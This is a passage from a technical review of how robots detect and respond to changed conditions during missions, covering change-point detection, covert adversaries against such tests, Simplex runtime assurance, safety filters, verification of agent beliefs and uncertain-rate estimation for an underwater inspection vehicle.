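Here *γ* is the average number of observations between false alarms when nothing has changed. *D* is the information per observation that distinguishes the new value *p*₁ from the old value *p*₀, and it equals the average step of Page's score after the change. This expression for *D* applies to events that either happen or don't. Lorden proved that Page's test reaches the limit as false alarms become very rare. Fifteen years later, according to *Change-point detection for Lévy processes*, Moustakides proved that the test is optimal for any permitted rate of false alarms. These results assume independent observations, but *Minimizing Information Leakage of Abrupt Changes in Stochastic Systems* (2021) describes a similar bound by Lai that doesn't require independence.

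If the robot is allowed one false alarm per 10,000 observations, ln *γ* is 9.21. For a change from 0.3 to 0.8, *D* is 0.534 and detection takes about 17 observations. On its fiftieth mission, the vehicle's estimate was still far from the new value after 400 observations. For a change from 0.001 to 0.01, *D* is 0.0141 and detection takes about 655 observations.

The figure of 655 needs some caution, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are much rarer than this. A simple rule that raises an alarm whenever two events occur within 117 observations of each other does better. It gives a false alarm about once in 10,000 observations at the old rate, and raises the alarm after about 245 on average at the new rate. Page's test would need roughly 655 with its threshold set to ln *γ*, the usual choice in the theory, but that threshold is stricter than necessary here and allows less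 than one false alarm per million observations. The formula is more accurate for the change from 0.3 to 0.8.

Even 245 observations take a long time to collect, and the robot would experience the event two or three times along the way, or six or seven times over the full 655. It can survive that many momentary thruster failures, but probably not that many collisions. Relearning an event's probability from its own occurrences is therefore slowest for rare, dangerous events, and impossible if the first occurrence ends the mission.

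Because the delay in the formula grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, making them ten times rarer adds only about 4 observations to the delay in the first example. But many robots must react within a fixed time and can't accept any extra delay. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, considers the reverse problem, in which the designer specifies the permitted delay and then tries to minimise false alarms. In the first example, each observation removed from the permitted delay makes false alarms about 1.7 times as frequent.

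These delays also apply only if the designer knows the new value in advance. A test built for a rise to 0.8 is no use for detecting a fall to 0.1, because almost every observation after the fall lowers its score. A second test, built for the fall, would need about 79 observations to detect it. The first test is also poor at detecting a rise to 0.5, because its score would still tend downwards and only an unusual run of observations could set off the alarm. The robot can run several tests side by side with almost no extra computation, but each one adds false alarms.

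### Faster signals than the danger itself

Xie and colleagues point out that delay in the theory is measured in samples. A delay of 60 samples is two months at one sample a day, but one second at 60 samples a second. A robot can therefore detect a change much sooner by monitoring something it can measure often and that changes along with the danger, such as a motor's current or a thruster's vibration.

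Suppose a damaged thruster shifts the average motor current by half the standard deviation of its noise, and the robot samples the current 100 times a second. For normally distributed noise, *D* is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, or 0.125 here. At this sampling rate, one false alarm per 10,000 samples would mean one every 100 seconds, which is unacceptable. If false alarms are limited to one every ten hours, or 3.6 million samples, the formula gives a detection delay of 121 samples, or 1.2 seconds. Detecting the damage by waiting for the thruster to cut out more often could take hours.

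The estimate is optimistic because neighbouring samples of a current are usually similar and so carry less information than independent ones. The bigger difficulty is that a change in current doesn't reliably indicate whether the thruster is likely to fail. Weed around the propeller would raise the current without making the thruster less reliable, and a loose connector might cause a failure without first affecting the average current. Earlier failures or experiments are needed to establish how the signal relates to the danger, and that relation may change in a hostile setting.

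### Interval change-point detection

After an alarm, a robot that verifies itself during the mission still needs a new estimate to put into its model. Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*, provide both. Their method has four steps:

1. The robot updates a lower and an upper bound for each parameter, starting from a set of priors as described in the previous section.
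2. If the interval widens, a sign of prior-data conflict, the robot triggers the analysis.
3. The analysis looks back through the record for the most plausible change point.
4. The robot replaces its prior with one based on the data since the change point, and recalculates its estimates from that point on.

The third step does most of the work. Suppose the record contains *n* observations. For each possible change point *x*, let *a* be the frequency of the event up to *x* and *b* the frequency after it. If the event happened *N* times before *x* and *M* times after it, the likelihood of the record is

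$$L(x) = a^{N}(1-a)^{x-N}\; b^{M}(1-b)^{n-x-M}$$

The method treats all change points as equally likely beforehand and draws several thousand random samples of *x* in proportion to *L*(*x*). The average of the accepted samples is the estimated change point. Each sample also implies a value of *b*, and the lowest and highest of these become the new prior interval, so the new estimate reflects the uncertainty about when the change happened.

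Zhao and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated records, all with a prior interval of 0.2 to 0.4 and a true initial probability of 0.3. In the first record, the probability jumped to 0.7 after 500 observations. The method detected the change at observation 690 and estimated that it had occurred at observation 504. The new prior interval was 0.51 to 0.74, which contains the true value. Without the change-point method, the same estimator needed many more observations before its interval contained the true value.

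The table compares the delays for four of the records with Lorden's limit for one false alarm per 10,000 observations. The comparison favours the limit because it assumes that both values are known beforehand. Zhao and colleagues also don't report their trigger's long-run false alarm rate.

| Change in probability | Lorden's limit | Delay of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7, after 100 observations | 27 | 31 |
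| 0.3 to 0.7, after 500 observations | 27 | 190 |
| 0.3 to 0.5, after 500 observations | 106 | 476 |
| 0.3 to 0.4, after 500 observations | 408 | no alarm |

The same jump took six times as long to detect when it came later. The trigger responds when the average of the whole record leaves the prior interval, so old data slow it just as they slow an ordinary estimator. After 500 observations at 0.3, it takes about 167 more at 0.7 to move the average past 0.4, the edge of the interval. After 5,000, it would take about 1,670. If the new data are at 0.4, the average approaches the edge but never crosses it, which is why the trigger missed the change in the last row.

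A brief change can go undetected for the same reason. When the probability rose to 0.7 for only 100 observations and then recovered, the method did not detect the change. Narrowing the prior interval to 0.25–0.35 let it detect the rise, because the average then needed only about 70 observations to leave the interval, but it still missed the recovery. A sliding window of the latest 500 observations let it detect the small change to 0.4, at observation 924. With both a window and narrower priors, the method raised four false alarms on a record in which nothing changed. Zhao and colleagues report that these did little harm, since the interval almost always still contained the true value. A false alarm that makes a robot abandon its mission would do more harm.

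The method handles gradual changes poorly because it is designed to detect a single jump. When the probability rose steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 between observations 500 and 900, it did not raise an alarm until observation 1,003, and it estimated that the change occurred at observation 651. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model does not cover gradual changes and leave these to future work.

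Many robots have enough computing power to run this method. The first two steps are simple arithmetic, and the full analysis took between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds on a laptop. A robot's own processor may be slower, but it runs the full analysis only when the trigger fires.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated an underwater vehicle that measures an ocean property such as salinity and must make at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres. After 300 seconds, its active sensor slows from 6 measurements a second to 2. The trigger fires at 358 seconds, the analysis estimates that the change occurred at 299 seconds, and the updated model shows that the vehicle no longer meets its requirement. A cumulative-sum test given both rates might have raised the alarm within about 10 seconds, but it would not have supplied a new interval for the model. The vehicle can also use the estimated change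 point to identify the stretch of water it surveyed too thinly and should visit again.

That remedy works because the vehicle can go back. If the faulty sensor had been used to detect obstacles, operating on wrong assumptions for 58 seconds might have been fatal.

### Forecasting a violation

A robot can sometimes act before it breaks a requirement. *PRESTO* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) forecasts violations that result from gradual wear. It fits a statistical trend to the recent values of each parameter, extends the trend, and puts the predicted values into formulas that a model checker has solved in advance. This predicts when the whole system will miss its target, which is more useful than a warning about a single parameter because a large change in one parameter may be harmless while a small change in another may cause a violation.

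Fang and colleagues simulated a fruit-picking robot that must succeed with a probability of at least 0.8 and use no more than 30 seconds and 10 joules on average per picking attempt. They ran 3,000 simulations with randomly generated trends, each with six hours of measurements and a four-hour forecast. Depending on the requirement, 488 to 715 of the runs had their first violation within those four hours. The forecasts predicted all of these violations and gave no false warnings. The predicted times were neither early nor late on average, and the standard deviation of the error was about 8 to 11 minutes.

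Errors of that size matter if the robot waits until the last moment to respond. In the run that Fang and colleagues describe in detail, the robot missed its success target after 89 minutes, not the predicted 97. When they tried having the robot respond some time before the predicted violation, even the best margin, about 30 minutes, left roughly half of the responses either needlessly early or at risk of being too late. As the researchers added noise to the measurements, the forecasts became less accurate and tended to be late, because a random spike could break the requirement before the underlying trend did.

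PRESTO assumes that the trend continues and that the Markov chain has the right states. In the simulations, parameters could only stay constant or get steadily worse, so the lack of missed violations is little evidence of how PRESTO would perform when a robot's surroundings improve and deteriorate unpredictably. PRESTO does not forecast sudden jumps, and Fang and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that detect them, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues.

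*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, September 2026) presents a monitor that makes another kind of prediction. It uses a model of every sequence of events that a correctly working robot could produce. Each time the robot reports an event, the monitor checks whether the model allows it. If it doesn't, the monitor rejects the event, and its predictions no longer apply. If it does, the monitor examines every continuation that the model still permits. It declares a requirement guaranteed if every continuation satisfies it, and a violation inevitable if none do. Otherwise it gives no verdict yet.

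Ferrando and colleagues tested such a monitor on a rover inspecting a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover visits a series of waypoints, and if the radiation at one of them is too high, it must return to the entrance and abort. In one run, the monitor detected at the ninth event that the rover could no longer complete its mission, two events before the rover reported the abort. In a normal mission, the monitor determined eight events before the end that the rover had covered all the waypoints. It gave no early warning when the rover broke the rules, because it can reject a forbidden event only after it happens.

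Computation took about 2 milliseconds per event for the rover, but it slows sharply as model size increases. In artificial tests, the time grew from 0.3 milliseconds per event for a model with 10 states to about 0.7 seconds for one with 200, and preparing the larger model took more than six minutes.

The predictions hold only if the robot follows the model, as Ferrando and colleagues state repeatedly. For example, a rover might read high radiation and then get a wheel stuck in debris. By then the monitor has already reported that the rover will return and abort, and this report goes uncorrected because a stationary rover produces no forbidden event. The method saves the time between when an outcome becomes certain and when it becomes visible, but it doesn't shorten the learning delay, because it assumes that the model already describes what the robot can do.

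### An opponent who knows about the alarm

An opponent, unlike the sources of change discussed so far, can deliberately choose a change that the robot's tests are bad at detecting, most easily a small one. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse an opponent who knows how often the cumulative-sum test may give false alarms and makes the change smaller as that limit gets stricter. The average detection delay can then grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, rather than to its logarithm as in Lorden's result. A real attack can therefore take about as long to set off the alarm as chance does.

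An invented example shows why an opponent might prefer this. A vehicle estimates its position by adding up speed readings, one per second, with random noise of 10 cm/s. The test allows one false alarm per 10,000 readings. If the opponent adds 10 cm/s to every reading, the test detects it after about 18 seconds, when the position is wrong by 1.8 metres. If the opponent adds only 0.14 cm/s, detection takes about 4,600 seconds, according to standard approximations that Ramtin and colleagues show to be accurate for such small changes. By then the position is wrong by more than 6 metres. Making false alarms rarer would only help this opponent. The operator's best defence is probably a different measurement, such as an occasional position fix, which shows the accumulated error directly.

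A patient opponent can also exploit a robot that regularly relearns what is normal from its latest data. A series of small changes can move the baseline a long way without any single change looking suspicious. Keeping a fixed reference from before the mission prevents this, but the robot will then also raise alarms about harmless drift.

An opponent can also evade the test by making repeated short changes. Suppose the opponent repeatedly raises a probability from 0.3 to 0.8 for five observations, then restores it for ten. Page's score gains about 2.7 during each burst, far below the threshold of 9.2, and usually loses all of it before the next one. The alarm therefore rarely sounds, even though conditions are abnormal a third of the time. A test designed for a smaller lasting rise, to the average of 0.47, would detect the pattern after about 150 observations, but only if the designer had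 included one. The opponent could also provoke alarms deliberately until the operators raise the threshold or stop paying attention.

All of these tactics leave some trace in the data, but if the opponent changes something that doesn't affect the observations, *D* is zero and the formula gives an infinite delay for any algorithm. An example is a trap on a track that no robot has driven since the opponent laid it. Detecting it requires inspecting the track, and random inspections are better than a routine that the opponent can learn. A patrol that checks a random tenth of the tracks on each round takes ten rounds on average to reach any particular one, so the delay is long but finite.

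## Control designs that limit harm while the robot's model is wrong

A robot may need seconds or hours to detect a change, and until then it acts on outdated numbers. Some control designs limit the harm it can do in the meantime by restricting it to states from which a simple, well-understood manoeuvre can still keep it safe. However, calculating which states those are also relies on numbers that can change during the mission.

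### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design began as a way to replace software in factories and defence systems without shutting them down. Such systems often ran identical software on several computers and followed the majority. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) points out a paradox in this practice. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the new software and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new software has a bug, the whole system fails.

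The Simplex architecture lets new software run a machine while trusted software monitors it and takes over if the machine leaves its safety limits. Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process in "The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades" (1998). Sha set out the idea more generally in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

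Engineers now use a design called Simplex for runtime assurance. In Simplex, a monitor can switch the robot from an unverified controller to a verified one. The unverified, high-performance controller does the robot's normal work and may be too complex to verify, for example because it contains a neural network. The verified fallback controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a halt. Aircraft that pull up automatically before they hit the ground work on a similar principle.

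The fallback is useful only if it still works when the other controller has failed. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run the neural networks and the safety functions in two isolated parts of the same chip, so a crash or cyberattack that affects the neural networks should leave the safety functions unharmed. Their monitor can also switch to the fallback when the neural network delivers a command too late.

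The monitor only has to check that the robot is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. It does not have to evaluate whether the high-performance controller's commands are good. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance from which the brakes can stop it in time.

More complicated machines require an approximation of the recoverable set. Nesti and colleagues recommend Lyapunov methods where the machine and the fallback are simple enough. These methods use a quantity that keeps falling while the fallback is in control and find a region inside the true recoverable set, so any error is on the safe side. Reachability analysis instead calculates where the robot could go next from its present state, but it may need more computing power than a small robot has.

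### Switching early enough

The monitor must switch to the fallback before the robot reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because the monitor checks only at intervals and the fallback takes time to act. In one version of Simplex, three computers monitor one another. Sha and colleagues show that a faulty leader is removed from control within twice the longest sampling period after its fault becomes detectable, or within 0.2 seconds if that period is 0.1 seconds.

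Suppose a vehicle is travelling at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*. Its brakes can slow it by *b* metres per second every second, and the delay is *τ*. The monitor may leave the high-performance controller in charge only while

$$d > v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle covers 2 m during the delay and 10 m while braking, so the monitor has to switch at 12 m.

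This assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay, but an unverified controller might accelerate it. If the vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² for the full 0.2 seconds, it covers 2.04 m, reaches 10.4 m/s and needs another 10.8 m to stop, so the switching distance is 12.9 m. The monitor should allow for the strongest acceleration the motor can produce.

The design also needs a rule for returning control, because Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for taking control and returning it. At 10 m/s, for example, the fallback might take over when the vehicle has 12 m of clear space and return control only when it has at least 15 m.

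### Altering a command instead of replacing the controller

A safety filter is a gentler alternative to switching. It lets safe commands through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* calculated from the robot's state *x*. It is positive in the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands *u* that satisfy

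$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which *h* changes and *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In words, the safety margin may shrink no faster than in proportion to what is left of it. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a margin of zero may not shrink at all. For the guarantee to hold, at least one command that the robot can actually carry out must satisfy the condition in every safe state.

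For the vehicle, a natural choice of *h* is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, *d* − *v*²/2*b*. Leaving out the delay for simplicity, the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration *a*:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

The table gives this limit at 10 m/s, with braking at up to 5 m/s² and *α* set to 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
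|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

Without the delay, a switching monitor would let the vehicle continue at 10 m/s until it was 10 m away, then brake as hard as possible. The filter starts slowing it at 20 m, which makes the braking smoother but restricts the high-performance controller earlier. A larger *α* makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

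*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests using both a filter for individual bad commands and a switch to a fallback for more serious problems, such as a failed assumption or growing uncertainty.

### When the surface changes

Suppose the ground becomes slippery and the brakes can slow the vehicle by only 2.5 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s now takes 2 + 20 = 22 m. A monitor built for the old surface still triggers the fallback 12 m from the obstacle, which is 10 m too late, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The monitor and the fallback both worked as designed, but the recoverable set had shrunk and the monitor had no information about the change.

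The filter also fails to prevent a collision if it uses the old braking strength. But it starts slowing the vehicle earlier, so the collision happens at about 4 m/s, again ignoring the delay. This collision has less than a third of the energy of the one at 7 m/s.

Simplex handles software faults well, but engineers calculate its safety envelope from a fixed model of the machine, and physical damage can make that envelope invalid (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018, *RSimplex*).

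One answer is to set the vehicle's speed limit for the worst surface and apply it everywhere, even on dry ground. Suppose the vehicle's sensors reliably detect obstacles only up to 12 m away. If the designer assumes braking at 5 m/s², the limit can be 10 m/s, and a kilometre takes 100 seconds. If the designer assumes 2.5 m/s², the limit falls to 7.3 m/s and the kilometre takes 138 seconds. Allowing for ice that cuts braking to 0.5 m/s² lowers the limit to 3.4 m/s, and the kilometre takes almost five minutes.

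Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar speed limit for self-driving cars in *Synergistic Simplex*. The limit comes from the geometry of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Lidar is certain to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance from the sensor.

In a hostile setting, going slowly can also be dangerous. A robot that crosses a radioactive area at 7.3 m/s instead of 10 m/s receives 38% more radiation. Farrell and colleagues note that tight constraints can produce a system that is safe only because it has little autonomy left. The worst case also covers only the conditions the designer thought of. If the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 1.5 m/s², it needs about 35 m to stop from 10 m/s, so even a monitor that switches at 22 m will be too late.

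### Adapting the limit during the mission

The other option is to use the higher limit while conditions are good and lower it when they get worse. The robot must then measure the parameter before its safety depends on the value. Light braking reveals ice that leaves only a tenth of the normal braking strength, but it can't distinguish a braking limit of 5 m/s² from one of 2.5 m/s², because the vehicle slows exactly as commanded in both cases. In the filter example, the brakes first fall short about 12 m from the obstacle, when the vehicle is still moving at nearly 9 m/s and needs more than 15 m to stop. To detect the lower limit in time, the vehicle would have to brake harder than light braking from time to time, well away from any obstacle.

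The robot also needs enough distance to act on what it learns. If it discovers the slippery surface 15 m from the obstacle, at 10 m/s, it is already outside the new recoverable set and will hit the obstacle at 5 m/s even if it brakes immediately. It must always keep enough distance to stop even after the largest change that could happen before the next test, so the designer still has to know how large that change might be.

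Wang and colleagues make the same requirement precise in RSimplex. Their uncertainty monitor predicts how the machine should respond to the commands it has received and compares this prediction with the measured response. The smoothed difference estimates the disturbance caused by the fault. Because the estimate uses the commands actually sent, it stays accurate even if the high-performance controller is malfunctioning. Control passes to the fallback if the estimate exceeds a threshold or if the machine is about to leave the safety envelope. The threshold can therefore trigger the switch before the machine is near the edge of the envelope.

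One version of the fallback uses the same estimate to cancel as much of the disturbance as it can. Wang and colleagues prove that the damaged machine stays within *ε* of an ideal machine with no fault while this fallback controls it. They can then calculate where the ideal machine is safe and shrink that region by *ε*.

The proof assumes known limits on how strongly any fault can affect the machine, a minimum time between faults, and no failures of sensors or actuators. Covering larger faults increases *ε* and shrinks the envelope. If *ε* is too large, no safe starting states remain. More aggressive cancellation can reduce *ε* but may make the machine less stable.

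These assumptions matter in the braking example. Wang and colleagues use a pendulum-balancing cart with damaged wheels that increase friction. The extra friction acts like an added force, which the motor can largely counteract. A slippery surface is more like an actuator failure, because it limits how strongly the vehicle can brake. Once the vehicle has learned that only 2.5 m/s² is available, no command will make it brake at 5 m/s², so adapting can only help it slow down before the next obstacle.

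A robot that underestimates its brakes loses time, but one that overestimates them may crash. The monitor should therefore use the lower end of an interval estimate rather than the middle. A designer could also let the robot lower the estimate on weak evidence but raise it only on strong evidence. However, an opponent who can repeatedly create false signs of slippery ground can then keep the robot slow.

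### What testing adds for learned controllers

In their research agenda, Zheng and colleagues argue for these designs in robots that use foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data, to interpret scenes or plan actions. Engineers cannot yet fully verify realistic systems of this kind, and no set of tests can include everything a robot might meet in an open environment. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose letting the learned controller suggest actions but keep control only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for safe operation still hold.

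Testing remains essential in their scheme because it finds the situations in which the learned controller fails and provides thresholds that a mathematical model cannot, such as how uncertain the robot's perception may become before the monitor should intervene. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold is not a formal guarantee. A change in conditions may invalidate the tests behind it, even if the change does not immediately make the robot unsafe. For instance, engineers might set a threshold using camera images taken in clear air. In smoke, the neural network might misidentify objects while reporting high confidence, and the monitor would not intervene.

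A monitor also can't check everything that a proof refers to. Some requirements depend on future events or on physical states that no sensor measures, and others take too long to check. The argument for combining envelopes with tests is therefore strongest where a few measurable quantities, such as speed and distance, determine whether the robot is safe. This argument is a proposal for a research programme, not a report of a trial, so it doesn't measure how much safety the combination adds.

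### Decisions that are correct for what the robot believes

Robots also make decisions that speed and distance don't settle, such as when a search robot has finished and can leave. Fisher and colleagues proposed verifying such decisions separately from their outcomes, and *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) explains the method in detail. A program called a rational agent makes the robot's decisions, choosing actions based on its stored goals and beliefs about the world.

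An ordinary safety requirement has the form □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". It requires that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

$$\Box\, \mathbf{B}_{\text{agent}}\, \neg \text{bad}$$

where **B** means that the agent believes what follows. The agent must always believe that nothing bad is happening. This is much easier to check, because the program has a limited number of choices, whereas the effects of those choices in the world are practically endless. The checking tool can also run the actual program, so engineers don't have to trust a simplified copy of it.

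In one example, a robot searches for a survivor in a collapsed building, modelled as a three-by-three grid. Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. This result holds even if the sensors are wrong.

To prove that the robot would actually find the person, they had to add three assumptions:

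- the robot believes it sees a person exactly when one is in the same square
- the robot is always in the square where it believes it is
- the person does not move.

Rubble could easily break the second assumption. Suppose the robot's wheels slip and it stays in one square while believing it has moved to the next. It searches the same square twice, records the next one as empty, and leaves without the person. The proof still holds even though the mission failed, because every decision was correct given the robot's beliefs.

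When a second robot was added to lift rubble, Dennis and colleagues had to make another assumption, that every message from the searcher arrives, to prove that the lifter would come to believe the person was free. If an opponent jams the radio, the searcher believes it has sent for help, but the lifter never receives the location.

Zheng and colleagues give a similar example in which a learned perception system leaves a pedestrian out of the robot's map. The planner can then work correctly and still drive the robot into the pedestrian. Verifying the agent therefore removes errors in its decision-making but does not protect against false beliefs.

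The method at least produces an explicit list of assumptions, and engineers can monitor some of them. The search robot could compare the distance its wheels have turned with its distance from a landmark, and treat its position as unknown if the two don't match. It can't check that a person it hasn't found is staying still, so it might have to search some squares again.

### The self-adaptation loop

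Detecting an error in the robot's model is useful only if the robot then responds to it. Engineers often organise detection and response as a loop called MAPE-K, named after its four stages (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) and the knowledge they share. Farrell and colleagues describe it as a general pattern that does not specify how a particular robot carries out each stage. The methods from the earlier sections for estimating parameters and detecting change points would belong in the analysis stage.

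On the slippery surface, the loop might work as follows:

1. It monitors how much the vehicle slows during a brake test.
2. It analyses the result and finds that 2.5 m/s² fits better than 5 m/s².
3. It plans a lower speed limit and an earlier switching distance.
4. It executes the plan by sending the new limits to the controllers, and stores the new braking strength.

This may take several seconds, but the Simplex monitor has to act within 0.2 seconds. A robot therefore needs both, so that the monitor can enforce the current limits while the loop computes better ones.

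However, if the loop can change the numbers that the monitor uses, a fault in the loop can move the switching point too close to the obstacle, so engineers would have to verify the loop as carefully as the monitor. They could avoid some of this work by letting the loop tighten the limits by itself but requiring a separate check before it relaxes them.

Farrell and colleagues also describe ways to combine the loop with a belief-based agent. The agent can do the analysis and planning, or the loop can supervise the agent and change its goals, for example when the battery runs low. An agent can also act as an independent safety system that intercepts unsafe commands from a learned controller. One design for nuclear inspection runs the safety system alongside the control system because the nuclear industry requires the two to be independent.

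### When the fallback is dangerous

All these designs assume that the robot can do something safe when its normal controller can't continue. Sha and colleagues made the safety controller an optional part of Simplex, intended for machines that are not fail-safe, meaning those that can cause damage when they fail. Stopping is often a good fallback for a warehouse robot, but in a hostile setting it may be the most dangerous choice. A robot that stops near a radioactive source keeps receiving radiation, and one that stops in the open on a battlefield is an easy target. An underwater vehicle can't surface through thick ice.

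Returning to the start can be just as hazardous. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where a drone that loses its signal is supposed to retrace its path and land. The engineers had to treat this fallback as a hazard because the drone might fly too close to a surface or hit equipment and, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion. On a battlefield, a robot that always returns when it loses contact could also lead an opponent to its operators, and the opponent might jam its radio to make it return.

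Bansal and colleagues prove that their design always chooses a safe action, provided the robot starts in a region where at least one verified action will keep it there. If no such action exists, the region is empty and the proof offers no guarantee of safety.

Even a safe fallback can be too cautious. In the design that Bansal and colleagues build on, the safety system can only bring a car to a full stop. Their system first sends the learned planner the limits its plan would break, so that the planner can generate another. It uses the new plan if it passes the safety check and overrides the planner otherwise. This could let a robot steer around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. But replanning takes time, and at 10 m/s each extra 0.1 seconds adds a metre to the switching distance. The robot also still needs a safe last resort in case the second plan fails.

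The main reply to the objection is to give the robot several fallbacks and let it choose according to its situation. In RSimplex, Wang and colleagues allow any number of fallback controllers, each with its own safety envelope. The robot may use its high-performance controller while its state is inside at least one of these envelopes. When it has to switch, it uses a fallback whose envelope contains its current state. Wang and colleagues wanted to enlarge a small envelope, but the design could also include fallbacks as different as stopping, returning and hiding.

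In a hypothetical case, a vehicle under ice travels at 1 m/s through the water. One exit is 1.8 km upstream and another is 2.7 km downstream. The vehicle's only information about the current is that its speed is between 0 and 0.5 m/s.

| Fallback | Time with no current | Time with a current of 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream exit | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Downstream exit | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |

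With 50 minutes of battery left, the vehicle should head for the downstream exit, which it will reach whatever the current is. A vehicle that could only return upstream might be lost.

With 40 minutes left, however, at least one exit is within reach for every possible current, though neither is within reach for all of them. The safe exit depends on the current, which is still uncertain. Combining the two envelopes would wrongly suggest that the vehicle is safe, because each envelope is valid only for certain currents. If the vehicle can measure the current against the seabed in a minute or two, it should do so before choosing an exit.

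## Simulation and laboratory trials of robots that check themselves

A 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues simulates an underwater vehicle that, like the vehicle under the ice, must work out which plans its battery still allows, but does so repeatedly. It inspects the chains that anchor floating wind turbines to the seabed. If marine growth hides a chain, the vehicle can clean it with a water jet, but moving water and poor visibility may make the attempt fail. The vehicle can then try again or skip the chain. Trying again uses energy and risks damaging the chain or the vehicle, while skipping the chain means paying for another mission.

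### Rates instead of steps

The 2024 framework uses rates (events per unit of time) instead of counting steps as the 2018 framework did, so it can also calculate how long a mission will last and how much energy it will use. Both frameworks treat common events differently from one-off events.

A failed cleaning attempt is a common event. The engineers state a prior failure rate *λ*₀ and a weight *t*₀, which is now a length of time instead of a number of observations. After *n* failures in *t* units of cleaning time, the new estimate is

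$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0 + n}{t_0 + t}$$

As before, the vehicle applies the rule to a range of priors and keeps the lowest and highest results. The prior in this trial was weak. It put the failure rate at about 0.017 per unit of time, with a weight of 10 to 20 units. This amounts to less than 0.4 of a failure, so a single real failure counts for more than the engineers' prior beliefs.

The vehicle needs to clean each chain only once, so the model treats success as a one-off event, and there are no successes on that chain to count until it happens. Damage is also a one-off event. The earlier method for catastrophes gave only an upper bound on the rate, which is enough for an event the robot should avoid. The robot can't plan using only the highest rate at which it might succeed, so Zhao and colleagues also derive a lower bound.

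The engineers don't have to supply a full prior. They divide the possible rates into bands and say how confident they are in each. This is a familiar exercise in safety engineering, since the standard IEC 61508 also sorts safety functions into bands by how often they fail. For cleaning, the engineers in the trial were about 10% confident that the rate was below 0.12 per unit of time and 85% confident that it was between 0.12 and 0.90, which leaves 5% for anything higher. (The trial varied these figures at random, in the case of the limits by up to a factor of two. The calculations below use the low end.)

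If the true rate is *λ*, the chance of seeing no success in time *t* is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose each band *i* has confidence *θᵢ* and contains a single possible rate *λᵢ*. After *t* units without success, the expected rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i \theta_i\,\lambda_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}}{\sum_i \theta_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}}$$

The engineers haven't said where each rate lies within its band, so the framework searches for the positions that minimize this average and those that maximize it. Zhao and colleagues prove that no prior consistent with the engineers' statements gives a result outside these two bounds.

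The same method bounds the damage rate, with much smaller numbers. The engineers were 88% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100 million per unit of time and 10% confident that it was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. They set no upper limit on the rate for the remaining 2%, and that 2% almost entirely determines the upper bound for any mission of realistic length. After 1,000 units of safe cleaning, the bound is still about 8 in a million, roughly 800 times the 1 in 100 million threshold. The engineers could lower the bound a great deal by justifying an upper limit for that 2%.

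### Why failed attempts look dangerous

In an invented example, the vehicle has cleaned other chains for 20 units of time without a failure or any damage, but its first attempt on a new chain fails after 5 units. With the trial's priors, the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.009 to 0.034, and the lowest plausible cleaning rate falls from 0.107 to 0.078. If we ignore the tiny damage rate, the worst-case chance that an attempt fails rises from 8% to 30%, so the vehicle should set aside energy for an average of 1.4 attempts instead of 1.1.

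The estimates change more sharply if the vehicle keeps trying. In the model, a vehicle that plans to clean a chain tries until the chain is clean or something breaks. The table shows the bounds on the cleaning rate in the same invented case and the worst-case chance of damage before the chain is clean.

| Time on the chain without success | Cleaning rate | Chance of damage before success, at worst |
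|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.11–0.76 | 0.4% |
| 5 units | 0.08–0.34 | 0.4% |
| 8 units | 0.006–0.25 | 5% |
| 10 units | 0.001–0.23 | 23% |

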